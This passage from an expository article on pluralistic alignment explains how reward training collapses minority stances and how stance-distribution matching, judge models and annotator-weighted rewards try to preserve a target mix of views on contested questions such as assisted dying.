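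Training with a reward model had similar effects. The minority's view can be lost in the reward model, before the language model's training starts. When a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side, the reward model still scored the majority's answer higher on most questions. Under the strongest reward pressure, the default reached 93 percent, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55/45 split, it reached 70 percent.

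Each setting had a single run, and the training signal directly favoured one side of a value. RLVR on mathematics has no such signal, so these results don't show that it makes a model less steerable. But they do mean that researchers studying the effects of training can't use a model's default stance to measure its steerability.

### A target share for each stance

Simply training less would preserve more stances but lose some of the benefits of the reward. Dierking and colleagues instead add a second penalty to the KL-regularised objective:

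$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of stances in the model's answers, $q$ is a target distribution that the developer chooses, and a smaller $\eta$ enforces the target more strictly. If $p_R(s)$ is the share that stance $s$ would have without the target, its share at the new optimum is

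$$p^*(s) \propto p_R(s)^{\eta/(\beta+\eta)}\;q(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}$$

In the earlier example with $\beta = 50$, a reward gap of 0.1 turned a 70/30 split on assisted dying into 99.7/0.3. With a 50/50 target and $\eta = 1$, the optimum is about 53/47. Within each side, the answers keep the relative probabilities that the reward alone would have given them, so training can still favour better arguments over worse ones, both for and against legalisation. Splitting one answer into ten paraphrases leaves its side's share unchanged, whereas a whole-response entropy bonus would increase it.

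The reward still shifts the split away from the target. As $\beta$ grows, the odds approach the target odds multiplied by $e^{\eta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best rewards on the two sides. With $\eta = 1$ and a 50/50 target, a gap of 0.1 gives a 52/48 split, but a gap of 3 gives 95/5.

In practice, the training program has to estimate $p$ from samples. In *stance-distribution matching* (SDM), a language model judge places each sampled answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing views. The program then adds $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{q(s)}{\hat p(s)}$ to the reward, where $q(s)$ is the target share of stance $s$ and $\hat p(s)$ is its share of roughly the last 256 answers. With $\eta = 1$, if a stance should make up 25 percent of answers but has recently made up 10 percent, the next answer with that stance earns a bonus of 0.92, which becomes a penalty of the same size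 if the two shares are swapped.

The count pools questions on the same dimension, so a model could favour legal assisted dying in 100 out of 100 samples if it leaned the other way on enough other questions. Dierking and colleagues think the pooled target is arguably more natural. They reason that what matters in use is how often each perspective appears across questions, and that a target for each question would make the model change its stance whenever someone repeated a request. A pooled target is reasonable for an assistant's overall leaning, but it doesn't guarantee the range of stances on each issue that distributional pluralism requires.

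Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs, each with a reward for one value dimension and a stance target for another. In one, the rewarded side's default probability rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the reward conflicted with the target. These changes are relative to the untrained model, and a run with the reward but no target would show how much of the change in divergence the target caused. They call the evaluation preliminary and leave open whether SDM also preserves steerability.

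Both targets gave zero weight to the middle of the scale, where the judge puts balanced answers. Part of the improvement in the second run came from a fall in neutral answers from 24 to 14 percent. SDM with such a target therefore penalises the even-handed essay that OP-GRPO rewards. The table shows roughly how different objectives would score eight answers to the question on assisted dying, if SDM applied its target to that question alone:

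| Eight answers | Entropy bonus | Pass@8, either side accepted | OP-GRPO | SDM, 50/50 target without a middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight differently worded cases for legalisation | High | Full marks | Low | Low |
| One fixed case for and one against, four times each | Low | Full marks | Low | High |
| The same even-handed essay eight times | Zero | Full marks | High | Low |

The accuracy-driven objectives preserve variety in wording or the chance of a success. OP-GRPO preserves the considerations within an answer, and SDM preserves the proportions between answers. A developer who wants both effects from OP-GRPO and SDM would need to combine the two methods, for example by giving balanced answers a share of the target distribution.

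### Whether the judge can see a minority stance

SDM can only protect a stance that its judge recognises. As with yes-or-no labels, the two main objections to assisted dying would fall at the same end of the scale, so either could disappear without changing the count. The scale also can't represent views that don't fit between its two ends.

SDM's judge reports only which position an answer takes and is instructed to ignore how well the answer argues for it. This is easier than judging the answer's overall quality. *JudgeProfile* (2026) finds that model judges can agree about a response's attributes and still disagree in their overall judgment, because they weigh the attributes differently.

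Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are accurate, though. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that model judges agreed with one another far more than with trained human annotators, and warned that relying on them could entrench a shared bias that looks like consensus. Models can also be poor at matching opinions to groups. On survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, the untrained Llama-3.1 that Dierking and colleagues tested matched both answers to the right group only 13 percent of the time. Their judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, is a much stronger model, but it both supplied the training signal and scored the results. A check by people who hold the minority view would be more convincing than one by a second model.

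### Questions that should have one answer

Training a model to give each answer a target share of its responses would do harm on questions with a correct answer. If 20 percent of a population believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, a model trained to match public opinion would say so in a fifth of its answers. Wang and colleagues address this by allowing several answers on opinion survey datasets but only one on ETHICS. This choice is disputable because some ethical questions are as contested as any survey item.

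SDM uses a separate judge to pick the questions. The judge rates from 0 to 3 how differently people at the two ends of a value scale would answer, and the target applies to questions rated 2 or above. This detects disagreement, including disagreement in which one side is simply wrong. The test works for CDEval because its questions offer two reasonable answers by design. For ordinary users' questions, the developer would also need to test whether both answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues draw this distinction, but it would be much harder for an automatic judge to apply.

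### Who sets the shares

In SDM the developer chooses the target, which gives a company direct control over how often millions of people encounter a given opinion. One reply is that every objective produces some mix of stances. In ordinary training, the mix depends on the base model's text and small differences in reward, and nobody has to defend the result. An explicit target can at least be published and criticised. This supports stating each stance's share openly but gives no basis for choosing the shares.

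In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead take the shares from disagreement among human annotators. They train several reward functions and give each a weight. For any two answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. They then use each function to train a separate model. The system can show the models' answers side by side, let users choose a model, or draw one at random according to the weights. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that random draws preserve diversity across a population over repeated use.

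This means the developer no longer has to choose percentages, but someone must still choose the annotators. It also raises the question of which minority views to keep. Halpern and colleagues show that the system can exclude extreme views by dropping functions that disagree with annotators far more often than the best available function does. Suppose 90 percent of annotators always side with one view and 10 percent always side with the other. The majority's function disagrees with a random annotator 10 percent of the time and the minority's 90 percent, nine times as often. A cut-off at five times the best function's rate would remove the minority's function, whether its view was dangerous or merely unpopular.

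Asking the public which principles a model should follow can also exclude minority views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of a constitution, or set of principles for a model, that the AI company Anthropic drew up with members of the public. Majority votes selected the principles, so minority views were left out. The paper compares this problem with constitutional law, which protects minorities from ordinary majorities, and proposes giving models higher-level principles for balancing the values they serve. On assisted dying, such a principle might guarantee every reasonable position a minimum share of the model's answers, regardless of how popular it is. Someone would still have to decide which positions are reasonable and how large the minimum should be.
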